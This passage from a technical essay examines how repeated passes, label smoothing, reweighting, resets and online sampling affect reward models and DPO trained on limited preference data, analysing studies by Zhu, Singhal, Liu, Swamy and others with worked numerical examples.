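I_V(Wₜ → Y) ≤ I(Wₜ; Y) ≤ I(D, W₀; Y),

and the last step is the data processing inequality. Usable information can rise during replay, but the pool and the starting weights still set its ceiling. What rises is the amount extracted. (If V left out the best fixed prediction, I_V could exceed ordinary information, but only because the learner's starting point was artificially bad.)

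A more recent definition goes further in the same direction. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider all programs that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a time limit T. They choose the program P* that minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The length of P* is the dataset's epiplexity, the amount of structure a learner can extract within time T. The second term, evaluated at P*, measures what still looks random to that learner. Both depend on T, and a longer limit typically raises the epiplexity because the learner can find more patterns. The leading example is AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are short, yet the trained network contains megabytes of strategy, which it would be odd to count as nothing.

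AlphaZero is of limited help as a comparison for preference data. Enough computation can work out which moves win in chess because the rules determine them, but ten judges' votes do not determine the eleventh's. Computation can draw out whatever follows from the pool and the starting model, which does not include the opinions of people nobody asked. Finzi and colleagues also state that epiplexity does not guarantee relevance to a particular task. If judges consistently preferred longer answers, that habit would count as learnable structure whether or not it had anything to do with U.

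Their simplest way to estimate epiplexity can also become unreliable when records repeat. It takes the area under the loss curve above the final loss, and the loss on each batch must be measured before the model trains on that batch. On a second pass, the model has already trained on the batch, so a fall in training loss may reflect memorised labels, which would be wrongly included in the estimate as structure.

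### A single record taken to its limit

The fall in usable information at 10,000 passes came from unanimous votes. Pairs that only one judge compared are a more extreme case, and preference pools are full of them. The three-response example of Zhu and colleagues isolates this problem. Its pool compares the best response with one rival 1,000 times but with the other only once, and that single comparison has a 27% chance of being wrong.

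Write d for the fitted reward of the recorded winner minus that of the loser. The loss on this record is −log σ(d), and a gradient step of size 1 raises d by

1 − σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^d).

This is always positive, so d has no resting point and full optimisation sends it to infinity. Treating the passes t as continuous gives (1 + e^d) dd = dt, and starting from d = 0,

d + e^d = t + 1.

At t = 100, d is about 4.57 and the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 0.99. The table uses the actual steps, for which d is very slightly larger than the formula gives. Its last two columns show the average loss on new judgements of the same pair. A model that gave each outcome a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69, and one that used the true rewards would score 0.58.

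| Passes | Confidence in the recorded winner | Loss on new judgements, record right | Loss on new judgements, record wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.71 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.24 | 3.36 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.86 | 5.05 |

The loss rises even when the recorded preference favors the better response. That response would win 73% of the time, but by the tenth pass the model's confidence in it is so far above 73% that the model predicts worse than an untrained one. If the recorded preference favors the worse response, 100 passes produce 99% confidence in a response that would lose 73% of the time.

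The fitted gap for the well-covered pair, by contrast, settles near the true value of 1, with a standard error of 0.07, and stays there however long training continues. Replay therefore does damage mostly where the pool has few comparisons. That damage also affects the policy, because an infinite reward outweighs any penalty β. A policy optimised against a wrong record would choose the third response every time.

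Zhu and colleagues prove a general version. For any pool size n above 500, they construct a three-response problem in which full optimisation has at least a 0.09 probability of making the loss on new comparisons arbitrarily large. Each comparison involves the rare response with probability 1/n, so that response appears exactly once about 37% of the time, and 27% of 37% is roughly 10%. The large loss comes from limited data with uneven coverage. If every pair keeps a fixed share of the comparisons as the pool grows, the fitted rewards converge to the true ones.

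### Why stopping early helps

Zhu and colleagues also calculate what a single gradient step does when all the rewards start equal. Let n₊(a) be the number of comparisons that response a won and n₋(a) the number it lost. After one step on the whole pool,

r(a) − r(b) = c · [(n₊(a) − n₋(a)) − (n₊(b) − n₋(b))],

where c depends on the step size. So one step scores each response by its wins minus its losses. Suppose that the first response won 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second and lost its only comparison with the third. Its net score is 461, the second response's is −462, and the third's is 1. The first response comes out well ahead of the third, even though the only record comparing them says otherwise.

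Under this rule, a rarely compared response scores close to zero whatever its record, which protects the policy from flukes. But the rule can also rank a frequently compared response above one with a better record. A response that won 600 of 1,000 comparisons scores 200, while one that won all 100 of its comparisons scores only 100. The rule also ignores the strength of the opponents. Further passes correct these errors for well-covered pairs but inflate the score differences for rare ones, and no single stopping point is best for both.

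Theory for the logistic loss supports early stopping more broadly. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) considers models with more parameters than records when the true probabilities have the logistic form. Gradient descent is calibrated if it stops early, meaning that its predicted probabilities approach the true ones, but not if it runs to the limit. To guarantee few classification errors, a fit that gets every training label right can need exponentially many records, whereas the early-stopped fit needs only polynomially many.

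The best stopping point also depends on what the developer wants from the model. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) divides prediction error into calibration error and refinement error, which is roughly the error that remains after correcting the probabilities. In regularised logistic regression, the two reach their minimum at different strengths of regularisation. The paper recommends minimising refinement error during training and correcting calibration afterwards. For a reward model, the simplest correction is to multiply every reward by one positive constant, chosen on held-out judgements. This has the same effect on the policy as changing β. It leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so it can't correct a ranking learned from the wrong record.

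### Iterative Data Smoothing

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is to weaken the labels as training proceeds. They call it Iterative Data Smoothing. Each record compares a first response a with a second response b, and its label y starts at 1 if a won and 0 if b won. Every epoch then has two updates:

1. Take a gradient step of size α on the cross-entropy loss, using the current labels.
2. Replace each label y with (1 − β) · y + β · σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward model after the first update. (This β, between 0 and 1, is separate from the policy penalty.)

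The method relies on the relative speeds of its two updates. A pair's reward gap changes at a rate proportional to the number of records that compare it, while labels soften at the same rate β for every pair. If a pair has many records, its gap reaches a good fit before the labels change much. If it has only one, the model still predicts about 50% as the label falls toward that value, and the reward update vanishes.

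Suppose each record moves its pair's gap with a step size of 0.001, β is 0.03, and the pairs don't affect one another. Plain training brings the pair with 1,000 records to its observed 73% within about 30 passes, and would bring the pair with one record to 99% after about 100,000 passes. With smoothing, the first pair settles at about 71% and the second at 50.4%. In this example, a developer who stopped plain training after 30 passes would do about as well. Smoothing is more useful when nobody knows where to stop, or when shared parameters make it harder to fit one pair without overfitting the other.

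At least in the published theory, smoothing must also be stopped at the right time. Zhu and colleagues analyse a pair of differential equations for the gap and its label. The equations' only resting point is a gap of 0 and a label of one half, so smoothing that ran to the end would erase even the preference learned from the 1,000 comparisons. Their guarantee therefore covers only runs long enough to fit the common pairs and short enough that β times the number of passes remains small. The equations overstate this erasure because they give all records of a pair one shared label strength, while the rule they approximate updates each record separately. Under that rule, labels for a's wins fall and labels for its losses rise until they meet at the model's prediction, so the common pair above keeps most of its 73%.

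They simulated the method with 60 comparisons, first among 10 responses and then among 20. The loss on new comparisons eventually rose with ordinary maximum likelihood but kept falling with smoothing until training converged. They ran only one random seed in this setting, and the comparison of final policies depends heavily on which records the seed produces. They also report a test with neural reward models.

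Smoothing acts as a prior that rarely compared responses are about equally good. This sensibly protects against the 27% of lone records that are wrong, but it also discards most of the evidence in the 73% that are right.

### Reweighting

Label smoothing reduces the influence of some records by changing their labels, and a developer can also reduce it directly by weighting the loss. The effect depends on whether the assumed preference model is correct.

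Suppose that the Bradley–Terry model holds and the reward model can represent the true rewards. At those rewards, the model predicts every win probability correctly, so the expected error is zero for each pair separately. Multiplying these errors by any positive weights still gives zero. The weighted fit therefore has the same target as the unweighted one, and with enough data it converges to the same rewards. The weights affect only how noisy the estimate is. For n independent judgements of one pair, with weights w₁ to wₙ, the variance of the estimated win rate is the same as if there were

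(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

equally weighted judgements. Giving five of the ten judges a weight of 3 and the other five a weight of 1 makes this 400/50 = 8, so the ten votes are worth only eight. Weighting can never raise the figure above ten. The argument assumes that the developer sets the weights without looking at the labels. Methods that lower the weight of records the model disagrees with, such as that of Luo and colleagues, break this assumption and can shift the target itself.

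Real judges' preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes that many papers prove that the true parameters can be recovered when the data follow the model. It instead starts from the data and asks when the model can represent them. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes a population for which it can't. Each of three equal groups of people has a firm preference between two of three responses and is otherwise indifferent. Overall, the first response beats the third, the third beats the second, and the second beats the first, each two thirds of the time, and no set of scores can reproduce these results.

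With equal weights, the fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. If the developer instead gives zero weight to comparisons between the first and second responses, the model fits the remaining two pairs perfectly. The first response scores ln 2 more than the third, and the third scores ln 2 more than the second, so the predicted win rate in each pair is exactly two thirds. But the model now predicts that the first response beats the second 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. Dropping a different pair would make a different response the best. The weights therefore determine which response ranks highest and which judgements the model gets wrong, and the developer can't tell from the records which weighting is correct. More passes only bring the model closer to the fit defined by the chosen weights.

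The same thing happens when nobody sets weights on purpose, because the number of times each pair appears in the pool acts as a weight. Munos and colleagues point out that, in general, a fitted reward depends on the distribution of responses in the comparisons, even with unlimited data. They propose a model that predicts the winner directly from both responses and is much less sensitive to that distribution.

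In the extreme case where each pair appears only once and the model is flexible enough to fit every record, a record's weight determines only how fast the model overfits it. With weight w, the gap d for the single record above satisfies d + e^d = wt + 1 after t passes. A record of weight ½ reaches 99% confidence after 200 passes instead of 100, and its gap still grows without bound. The effect of reweighting therefore depends on when training stops.

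*Patterning in Practice* (2026) openly uses reweighting to choose which errors a reward model makes. The model is first trained on a public preference pool, Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, where it learns to rely on surface cues in the responses because they predict the judges' choices. The method estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change the loss on each part of RM-Bench, a test set for reward models. It uses these estimates to calculate a weight for every pair that should produce the changes the developers want, and the model is retrained with those weights. The retrained model will presumably predict the original pool's labels a little less well, because the cues were predictive there. The developers could not have identified reliance on these cues as a fault from the pool alone. They needed the benchmark, and they had to choose which of its losses to reduce.

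## Experiments on repeated passes over preference data

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model for a single pass because further passes soon made it worse at predicting held-out judgements. One pass became the usual practice. The model overfitted even within one pass when the team shuffled all the pairs from its labellers' rankings into one dataset, because the same response could appear in as many as eight separate updates. They instead processed all the pairs from a ranking together, so that each response contributed to only one update per pass.

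"One pass" can therefore mean quite different amounts of repetition. The results of extra passes also vary across later reports, from collapse to almost no change.

### Reward models that got worse

Zhu and colleagues also tested real language models. They relabelled a public set of dialogue comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of the true objective. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels. With ordinary training, the loss on test records began to rise after one or two passes. Model size seems to have made little difference to when overfitting began, although the largest model was 24 times the size of the smallest.

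According to *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere's technical report on a language model for businesses, reward models tend to memorise their training data, and their performance collapses on a second pass over it. The report gives no figures for the collapse, so it is hard to compare with other results.

Cohere responded by training in two stages on mostly different records. The first stage makes one pass over about 4 million lower-quality records relabelled by an ensemble of reward models. The second uses about 350,000 better records and a peak learning rate less than a tenth as high. If the ensemble's label for one of these better records contradicts the human annotation, Cohere moves the record to the first stage. The most trusted labels have a target probability of 0.999 instead of 1, so the loss is lowest at a reward gap of ln(999) ≈ 6.9, whereas a target of 1 would push the gap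 up without limit.

### Five passes with little harm

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied why RLHF makes answers longer. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets: about 18,000 human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), 100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and 40,000 synthetic comparisons of dialogue (RLCD). The models they went on to use were trained for one or two passes over the data. For a separate analysis they trained for five, and they mention that held-out accuracy had still not fallen significantly.

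The remark is brief and includes no accuracy figures for each pass. The standard model got 61.5% of WebGPT's roughly 1,600 evaluation records right, with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, so a fall of about a point could easily go unnoticed. It would be easier to see on Stack, which has 10,000 evaluation records.

Singhal and colleagues' analysis helps explain why so little happened. They tracked the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses in each training record from the second pass to the fifth. Most gaps stayed near zero and hardly changed, so the models were not memorising most records or even learning to predict them with much confidence. When the models did make strong predictions, they mostly favoured the longer response, including when it was the rejected one.

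### Why the results differ

| Study | Reward model | Learning rate | Measure | Effect of extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 125 million to 3 billion parameters | 0.00001 | Test loss | Rises after one or two passes |
| Cohere | – | Peak of 0.00004, then 0.000003 | Unspecified | Collapse on the second pass |
| Singhal and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | 0.00001 | Held-out accuracy | No significant fall after five passes |

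Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks correctly, whereas the loss also depends on the model's confidence. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly and is equally confident in every prediction. Its loss is 0.61 if that confidence is 70%, 0.76 if it is 90%, and 1.39 if it is 99%. The last two are worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every pair 50% odds. The loss that Zhu and colleagues measured could therefore have risen even if accuracy barely changed.

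Before training InstructGPT on preferences, Ouyang and colleagues taught the model to imitate written demonstrations. Its validation loss began to rise after one pass, but they trained it for 16 passes because human ratings of its answers kept improving. Although imitation is a different task from predicting preferences, this result shows that a rising validation loss doesn't necessarily mean a model is getting worse at its intended purpose.

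The learning rate is a weaker explanation for the difference between Zhu and Singhal, since both teams used 0.00001. It could matter more in Cohere's case, where the first stage peaked at four times that rate. Model size doesn't explain much either. If larger models memorised more, the 7-billion-parameter models should have degraded most, but they seem to have degraded least.

The number of trainable weights may matter more than the total number. Singhal and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains small matrices added to it. They describe it mainly as a way to fit reinforcement learning into limited memory, but they also mention merging LoRA adapters into the reward models, so those models probably had far fewer trainable weights than their size suggests. That would make memorisation harder, which would be consistent with the small reward gaps.

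Label noise should make extra passes more harmful, because a model that memorises wrong labels learns false preferences. The three datasets used by Singhal and colleagues probably differ considerably in noise, but without separate results for each pass, we cannot tell how noise changes the effect of extra passes. Noise also does little damage if the model never fits the noisy records, and the number of passes is a poor guide to how closely a model has fitted its data.

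### DPO can get worse without repeating anything

With DPO, a fall in quality on a later pass may have little to do with repetition. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Mistral-7B-Instruct on between 1,000 and 12,000 preference records. GPT-4o compared its answers with those of the model before preference training. On the Orca dataset, the trained model's win rate rose to about 60% by 9,000 records, but on UltraFeedback it fell as the number of records increased.

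The added records were new, so extra passes did not cause the fall. Just and colleagues suggest that DPO overfitted and exploited length. In UltraFeedback the preferred responses average 1,305 characters and the rejected ones 1,124, whereas in Orca the preferred responses are shorter. Adding records whose preferred responses are longer can train a policy to write longer responses as effectively as more passes can.

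Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback with DPO mixed with ordinary imitation, its score on a general reasoning test began to fall after about 400 updates. At their batch size of 128, that is roughly 51,000 records, fewer than the standard paired version of the dataset contains. If they used all of it, the decline began during the first pass.

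To attribute a fall in quality to repetition, an experiment needs a comparison run with the same number of updates on distinct records. Without one, the model could be worse after the second pass because of repetition, too much optimisation, or a surface cue rewarded in the preference data.

Just and colleagues also got better results from the same number of records by asking the model to explain why each preferred response had won, then training it both to produce these explanations and to prefer the winning responses. On Orca, 3,000 records with explanations gave about the same win rate as 9,000 without, and using more records with explanations raised it above 66%. The explanations had to match the records. When the researchers shuffled them between records, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with the one trained on matching explanations.

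In the main experiments, the starting model itself wrote the explanations, given the label showing which response had won. The explanations are therefore computed from D and W₀, and the bound on information applies to them. The improvement must come from better extraction. It is less clear what the model extracted, because its answers on Orca were less than a fifth as long as those of the ordinary DPO model, and the judge was another language model. Just and colleagues also tried explanations written by other models, which can bring in information from those models' weights.

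### Two hundred updates on one batch

In reinforcement learning, early repetition can cause primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experiences in a way that damages later learning. Primacy bias concerns a model's ability to learn from new records, rather than its current predictions, as in ordinary overfitting.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of early repeated updates in DPO. They trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical preference data. The first copy received the standard single update on each batch. The second received 200 updates on one small batch, then trained on the remaining data in the normal way. After both copies had trained on all the data, the second copy's performance in mathematics had still not recovered.

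This is the closest that Liu and colleagues come to testing pure replay. Both copies had access to the same records, so I(U; D) was the same for both. Repetition at the beginning seems to have reduced how much the copy with the bad start could learn from the later records. If so, replay can waste computation and also lower I(U; θ) at the end of training, even when the later records are good.

The test is much more extreme than a second pass over a large pool, though. It used a single small batch for 200 updates, whereas in a second pass thousands of other records come between one use of a record and the next. The two copies also differed in the total number of updates. A third copy that began with 200 additional updates on varied records would have shown how much of the damage came from repeating one batch and how much from moving the weights so far so early.

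### Replay with resets

Liu and colleagues nevertheless wanted the benefits of frequent replay, and designed a method called Reset Replay to avoid the damage. It visits each batch of prompts and trains on it three times by default. Each replay has the following steps:

1. The policy writes five new responses to each prompt. An existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, ArmoRM, scores them, and the best and worst form a new preference pair.
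2. For each prompt, the method chooses at random between this new pair and the original one. The chance of using the original is 5/6 on the first replay, 2/3 on the second and 1/2 on the third.
3. Part of the network moves halfway back to its starting weights, according to the formula θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ₀ with α = 0.5.
4. The policy makes an update on a mixture of the DPO loss and plain imitation of the preferred response. Imitation has a weight of 1/6 on the first replay, 1/3 on the second and 1/2 on the third.

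After every replay, the updated policy also becomes the new reference model for DPO. On average, the three replays use the original pair twice (5/6 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 2) and a new pair once. The name is only partly accurate, since a third of the training pairs are new responses with new labels from an outside model.

The method was tested on 8,000 mathematical problems and three small models. These are the average percentage scores on six mathematics tests, with DPO as the training loss.

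| Model | Before training | DPO, one pass | Three rounds of new responses, no resets | Reset Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.6 | 26.1 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Phi-3 mini | 23.4 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 23.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 37.1 | 37.1 | 36.9 | 38.0 |

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other preference losses. Reset Replay beat both alternatives in all 15 combinations of model and loss, so its advantage is unlikely to be due to luck. The size of that advantage is much less certain. Two of the six tests are competition exams with 40 and 30 problems, and they count as much towards the average as tests with thousands. One extra correct answer on the 30-problem exam raises the average by nearly 0.6 points. With DPO, between half and two thirds of each model's gain over a single pass comes from one or two problems on these exams.

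The Qwen results contain further evidence of noise. A separate comparison in the same paper gives Reset Replay an average of 39.9 for what appears to be the same model and method, nearly 2 points higher than in the main results. The difference comes almost entirely from four competition problems and is more than twice the 0.8-point gain over ordinary DPO.

In that comparison, Liu and colleagues also tried a much simpler remedy, plain DPO with a higher penalty β. Raising β from 0.01 to 1 lifted Qwen's average from 37.1 to 39.6, close to the 39.9 for Reset Replay. For Llama, the best setting reached 27.5, against 28.4 for Reset Replay. At least for Qwen, much of the apparent benefit of replay may be the benefit of a better-chosen penalty.

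Results on newer models are uneven. On five Qwen3 models, Reset Replay raised the average score on two mathematics tests at 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters, but lowered it from 44.9 to 44.3 at 1.7 billion and from 43.5 to 41.1 at 8 billion. The largest improvement was at 14 billion, where plain DPO had lowered the score on grade-school problems from 64.3 to 51.5. With Reset Replay, it was 69.3.

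### Whether any test isolates replay

Liu and colleagues did not test a variant that reuses only the stored records. The variant without the imitation loss still mixed in new responses, and the variant that kept the loss but removed the original pairs trained only on new pairs.

The most informative variant removes the resets by setting α to 1. On Llama, it scored 41.7 on grade-school problems and 36.1 on a harder test. The full method scored 43.0 and 37.9, and one pass of plain DPO scored 40.6 and 36.7. Without resets, three replays therefore scored about a point higher than one pass of plain DPO on the first test and about half a point lower on the second, even with new labelled responses. The resets seem to account for most of the benefit on these two tests.

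It is less clear why resets help. Liu and colleagues argue that resets preserve plasticity, the network's ability to keep learning, and they measure the share of dormant neurons, those whose activity hardly varies from one token to the next. After 200 updates, 59% of Llama's neurons were dormant with plain DPO and 17% with resets. For Qwen, the figures were 26% and 13%. They describe the dormant share under plain DPO as rising steadily, which is roughly true of Llama, but Qwen's share peaked at 44% after 40 updates and then mostly fell. They also say that resets limit how far the weights drift, but after 200 updates the distance from the starting weights was almost the same with and without resets.

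Comparing different numbers of replays does not isolate the effect of repetition either, because each replay adds five scored responses per prompt. A model trained with five replays has used 25 scores per prompt, compared with five for a model trained with one. Two, three or five replays per batch worked better than one, and ten made performance worse despite the resets. Liu and colleagues suspect that the best number of replays would be lower for tasks with more ambiguous answers, because the policy would begin to fit noise in the reward.

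They present the method as a way of drawing more from limited data, and in one sense it is, since the number of mathematical problems stays at 8,000. But the data that enter training include ArmoRM's scores. If V stands for that model's weights, the bound from before becomes

I(U; Wₜ) ≤ I(U; D, W₀, V).

V reflects judgements that are not in D, so an improvement could come from better use of the old pairs, from ArmoRM, or from both. Setting the probability of using the original pair to 1, while keeping the three replays and the resets, would separate these effects.

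### Replaying the failures

A developer can also replay only the records that the model still gets wrong, which reweights the data by difficulty. This works well when an outside check makes the label reliable, as with the answer to a sum, because a failure then means that the model has something left to learn. The DPO gradient already gives more weight to pairs that the model's implicit reward ranks incorrectly.

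Some failures are inevitable when preferences are noisy. If the true reward gap between two responses is 1, the better one wins 73% of the time, and a model with the right rewards still fails on the other 27% of records. If the developer replays each of those failures once per pass, they count double, the fitted gap falls from 1 to 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31, and the predicted win rate falls to 58%. Counting them three times gives a gap of 1 − ln 3 ≈ −0.10, so the model ranks the worse response higher. The other 73% of the records then become the failures. If the developer keeps updating the list, the fitted gap will hover near zero, even though the pool recorded a clear preference.

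Sometimes the failures do have a common cause. In the experiments of Singhal and colleagues, most of the confidently wrong predictions were cases where a shorter response had won, and replaying those cases might weaken the model's preference for length. Luo and colleagues propose the opposite, a reliability weighting that would give such records less influence. Either approach could be right for a given pool, because a record that contradicts a confident prediction may be mislabeled or may be a useful counterexample to a learned bias, and the record alone isn't enough to tell which.

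Singhal and colleagues tried a similar but cruder method. They trained new reward models on about half of each dataset, choosing records in which an earlier model had low confidence. Accuracy fell on all three datasets, from 61.5% to 58.8% on WebGPT, from 70% to 59.5% on Stack, and from 80% to 77.2% on RLCD. The correlation between reward and length also fell, most on Stack, from 0.55 to 0.31. Having only about half as much data must account for some of the lost accuracy, but the harder records were clearly not a substitute for the full datasets.

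### What a lower held-out loss means

Suppose a reward model's held-out loss is 0.60 nats after one pass and 0.58 after two. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693, so the first pass provided about 0.13 bits of usable information per judgement, and the second raised this to 0.16. The extra 0.03 bits are a real improvement, but they come from extracting more from the same data, not from new evidence about U.

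Whether an improvement in held-out loss reflects real prediction also depends on how the developer splits the records. Suppose a developer holds out one of the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses and trains on the rest. In 28 of the 36 cases, at least one response ranks between the two, so the model can infer the held-out answer from the training pairs (if A beat B and B beat C, then A beat C). A model that memorised every ranking would score very well on this test without learning anything that applied to new prompts. Its held-out loss could keep falling through many passes and hide the overfitting. Holding out whole prompts avoids this problem.

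Early stopping uses held-out labels to select models as well as to evaluate them, and choosing one of m saved models by its held-out loss can add as much as log₂ m bits of information. In their neural-network experiments, Zhu and colleagues found it helpful to return to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at the end of every epoch and resume training from it. If there were four checkpoints to choose from in each of ten epochs, these choices could add as much as 20 bits in total. This is a sensible use of validation data, but it means that some of the improvement over many epochs comes from judgements outside the training pool.

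They rightly measured the result on separate test records. Singhal and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on their evaluation sets stopped rising, and reported accuracy on the same sets. The likely bias is small, but large enough to matter when testing whether a second pass gained or lost a point. If two checkpoints were equally good and their errors on WebGPT were independent, reporting the better score would exaggerate accuracy by about 0.7 points on average, and less if both tended to miss the same records.

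Low validation loss also doesn't guarantee that a policy trained against the reward model will keep improving. Zhu and colleagues took the ordinary reward model at the point in training where its validation loss was lowest, then trained a policy against it. Within a few thousand steps, the score from the 6-billion-parameter model had begun to fall while the learned reward was still rising. The validation pairs came from the original dataset, and by then the policy was writing responses that the dataset did not cover.

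## Experiments in which a model labels new responses

A policy can improve even when it writes responses unlike any in its pool. In the standard two-stage pipeline, a reward model fitted to the pool scores the policy's new responses, and the policy often improves without any new human judgements. This is the hardest case for the view that reuse adds no evidence, because a policy trained this way can beat one trained with two passes over the recorded preferences.

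### A controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues tested this on summarising forum posts, using Pythia language models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate about 117,000 reference summaries. The preference pool held about 92,900 records.

Both arms of the experiment used DPO, so a difference in training algorithm could not explain the result. The offline arm trained on the recorded pairs. For the online arm, the researchers fitted a reward model to the same records, starting from the same imitation-trained network with one linear layer added to produce a score. The policy then generated 25 summaries for each prompt, about 2.3 million in all. The reward model ranked the summaries for each prompt, and the top and bottom ones became a new preference pair. The policy generated all its summaries before training began, so the new pairs were also a fixed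 dataset.

| Policy | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Recorded pairs | – |
| Online DPO from the imitation model | New pairs | – |
| DPO for two epochs | Recorded pairs | Recorded pairs |
| Online DPO from the DPO policy | Recorded pairs | New pairs |

GPT-4o judged the summaries on 600 test prompts, and the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds. Training on the new pairs produced better policies than training on the recorded pairs, both in a single pass and in the second of two passes. For policies that started from the imitation model, the advantage was 10 to 12 percentage points of win rate, and it stayed about the same when the researchers used smaller fractions of the pool. A win rate measured on 600 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

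The online policies might have learned to produce responses that GPT-4o in particular favors. To check, Swamy and colleagues also scored the policies on a combination of fit to the recorded preferences and closeness to the starting policy. A round of online DPO improved this score too. The score depends only on those preferences and the starting policy, so at least this part of the gain was available from the start, and offline DPO had missed it.

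The two arms differed slightly in more than their data. Two-epoch DPO was penalised throughout for drifting from the imitation model, whereas online DPO from the DPO policy was penalised only for drifting from that later policy, which left it freer to move. The online arm also computed its loss at the sampling temperature of 0.1. This multiplies the raw scores behind each token's probability by 10, so the same β of 0.05 probably imposed a different penalty. Comparing the two one-pass policies avoids the first problem but not the second.

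### Why the two routes should agree

On paper, the detour through a reward model should make no difference. Swamy and colleagues prove this under three assumptions:

1. The reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of rewards.
2. Each stage of training reaches its exact optimum, and that optimum is unique.
3. The policy network can represent the best policy that the DPO loss allows.

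Both routes minimise the same loss on the pool, one over rewards r and the other over implicit rewards h. Under the first assumption, r and h range over the same set of functions, so both minimisations give the same function. The formula behind DPO then turns that function into the same policy on either route. The result holds for any number of records and any coverage.

On the earlier prompt, seven of ten judges preferred A. If A and B are the only possible responses, the starting policy writes them equally often, and β is 1, the reward model learns that A's reward exceeds B's by ln(7/3), and the best policy for that reward writes A 70% of the time. DPO fits the gap in h to ln(7/3) and reaches the same 70% directly.

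The second assumption is the least realistic, because a flexible model has no finite optimum when each pair appears only once in the data. Swamy and colleagues trained for one or two passes at a low learning rate, so both routes stopped well short of their endpoints. Their experiment therefore compares how far and in which direction each route had moved by then, whereas the theorem describes the endpoints.

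### Explanations that do not cover the whole gap

The labels on fresh samples come from a model fitted to the old records, though the samples may seem useful because they resemble what the policy now writes. Swamy and colleagues point out that sampling is not strictly necessary, since someone with the reward model and unlimited computing power could calculate the best policy without it.

Another possible explanation is that offline training controls drift badly. DPO computes its penalty only on recorded responses, so it doesn't measure the policy's drift towards responses outside the pool. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it, because adding an explicit drift penalty to DPO closed only part of the gap in earlier work, and because some methods without such a penalty perform well.

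Redundant data can also make a problem easier to solve. Filling in extra squares of a Sudoku that already has a unique solution adds no information, but it saves the solver a lot of work. If the new pairs help in this way, more of them should help more. To test this, the researchers also generated and scored summaries for the prompts from the imitation dataset. The win rate barely changed, although they describe the training set as nearly tripling (the sizes they list imply it grew to about 2.3 times its original size).

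This counts against the Sudoku explanation, but not decisively. The original online run already had the best and worst of 25 summaries for every prompt in the pool, so if most of the benefit of redundancy comes early, adding more would do little.

The pool contained summaries from many policies, and reward models may make better use of such varied data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower pool in which the imitation model wrote two summaries per prompt and GPT-4o picked the winner. Online DPO starting from the DPO policy still improved on that policy, which suggests that varied data are not essential. However, they ran two-epoch DPO only for the main experiment and one later test, not for this one, so the online policy had also trained for twice as long as the policy it beat.

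With the narrower pool, online DPO starting from the imitation model only roughly matched offline DPO, whereas with the original pool it had won by 10 to 12 points. The advantage of fitting a reward model and sampling again largely disappeared when the recorded responses already came from the starting policy. This suggests that much of the original gap came from the mismatch between the recorded summaries and those the policy would write, and less of it from using a reward model.

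Finally, reward models may generalise better than policies. Swamy and colleagues found that ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences better than the implicit rewards of DPO policies did, and were also better at picking the best of many new summaries. It remains unclear, however, why two networks with the same starting weights and training records should differ on held-out records.

### Is it easier to score a summary than to write one?

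Swamy and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the gap between generating and verifying. For many problems, checking an answer is easier than producing one. One example is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route only requires looking at each step once, but finding one can require an enormous search.

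A language model faces a similar difficulty because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it has written the text s and is considering the token a. With β set to 1 and a starting policy that treats all continuations equally, the best policy chooses a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

Q(s, a) = log of the sum of exp(r(y)) over every complete response y that begins with s and then a.

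A reward model only has to score the finished response, r(y), while the policy's score for each token has to summarise the rewards of everything that could follow. DPO fits these token scores directly, so on this view it must learn the harder function from the same records.

According to the hypothesis, a reward model fitted to a limited pool learns a fairly simple scoring rule, and reinforcement learning then searches for the best policy under that rule. Together, the two stages search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the recorded preferences equally well but behave worse elsewhere. Swamy and colleagues prove that offline training restricted to the smaller set would give the same policy as the two-stage route, provided the policy network can represent it. The only known practical way to impose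 the restriction is to train a reward model first.

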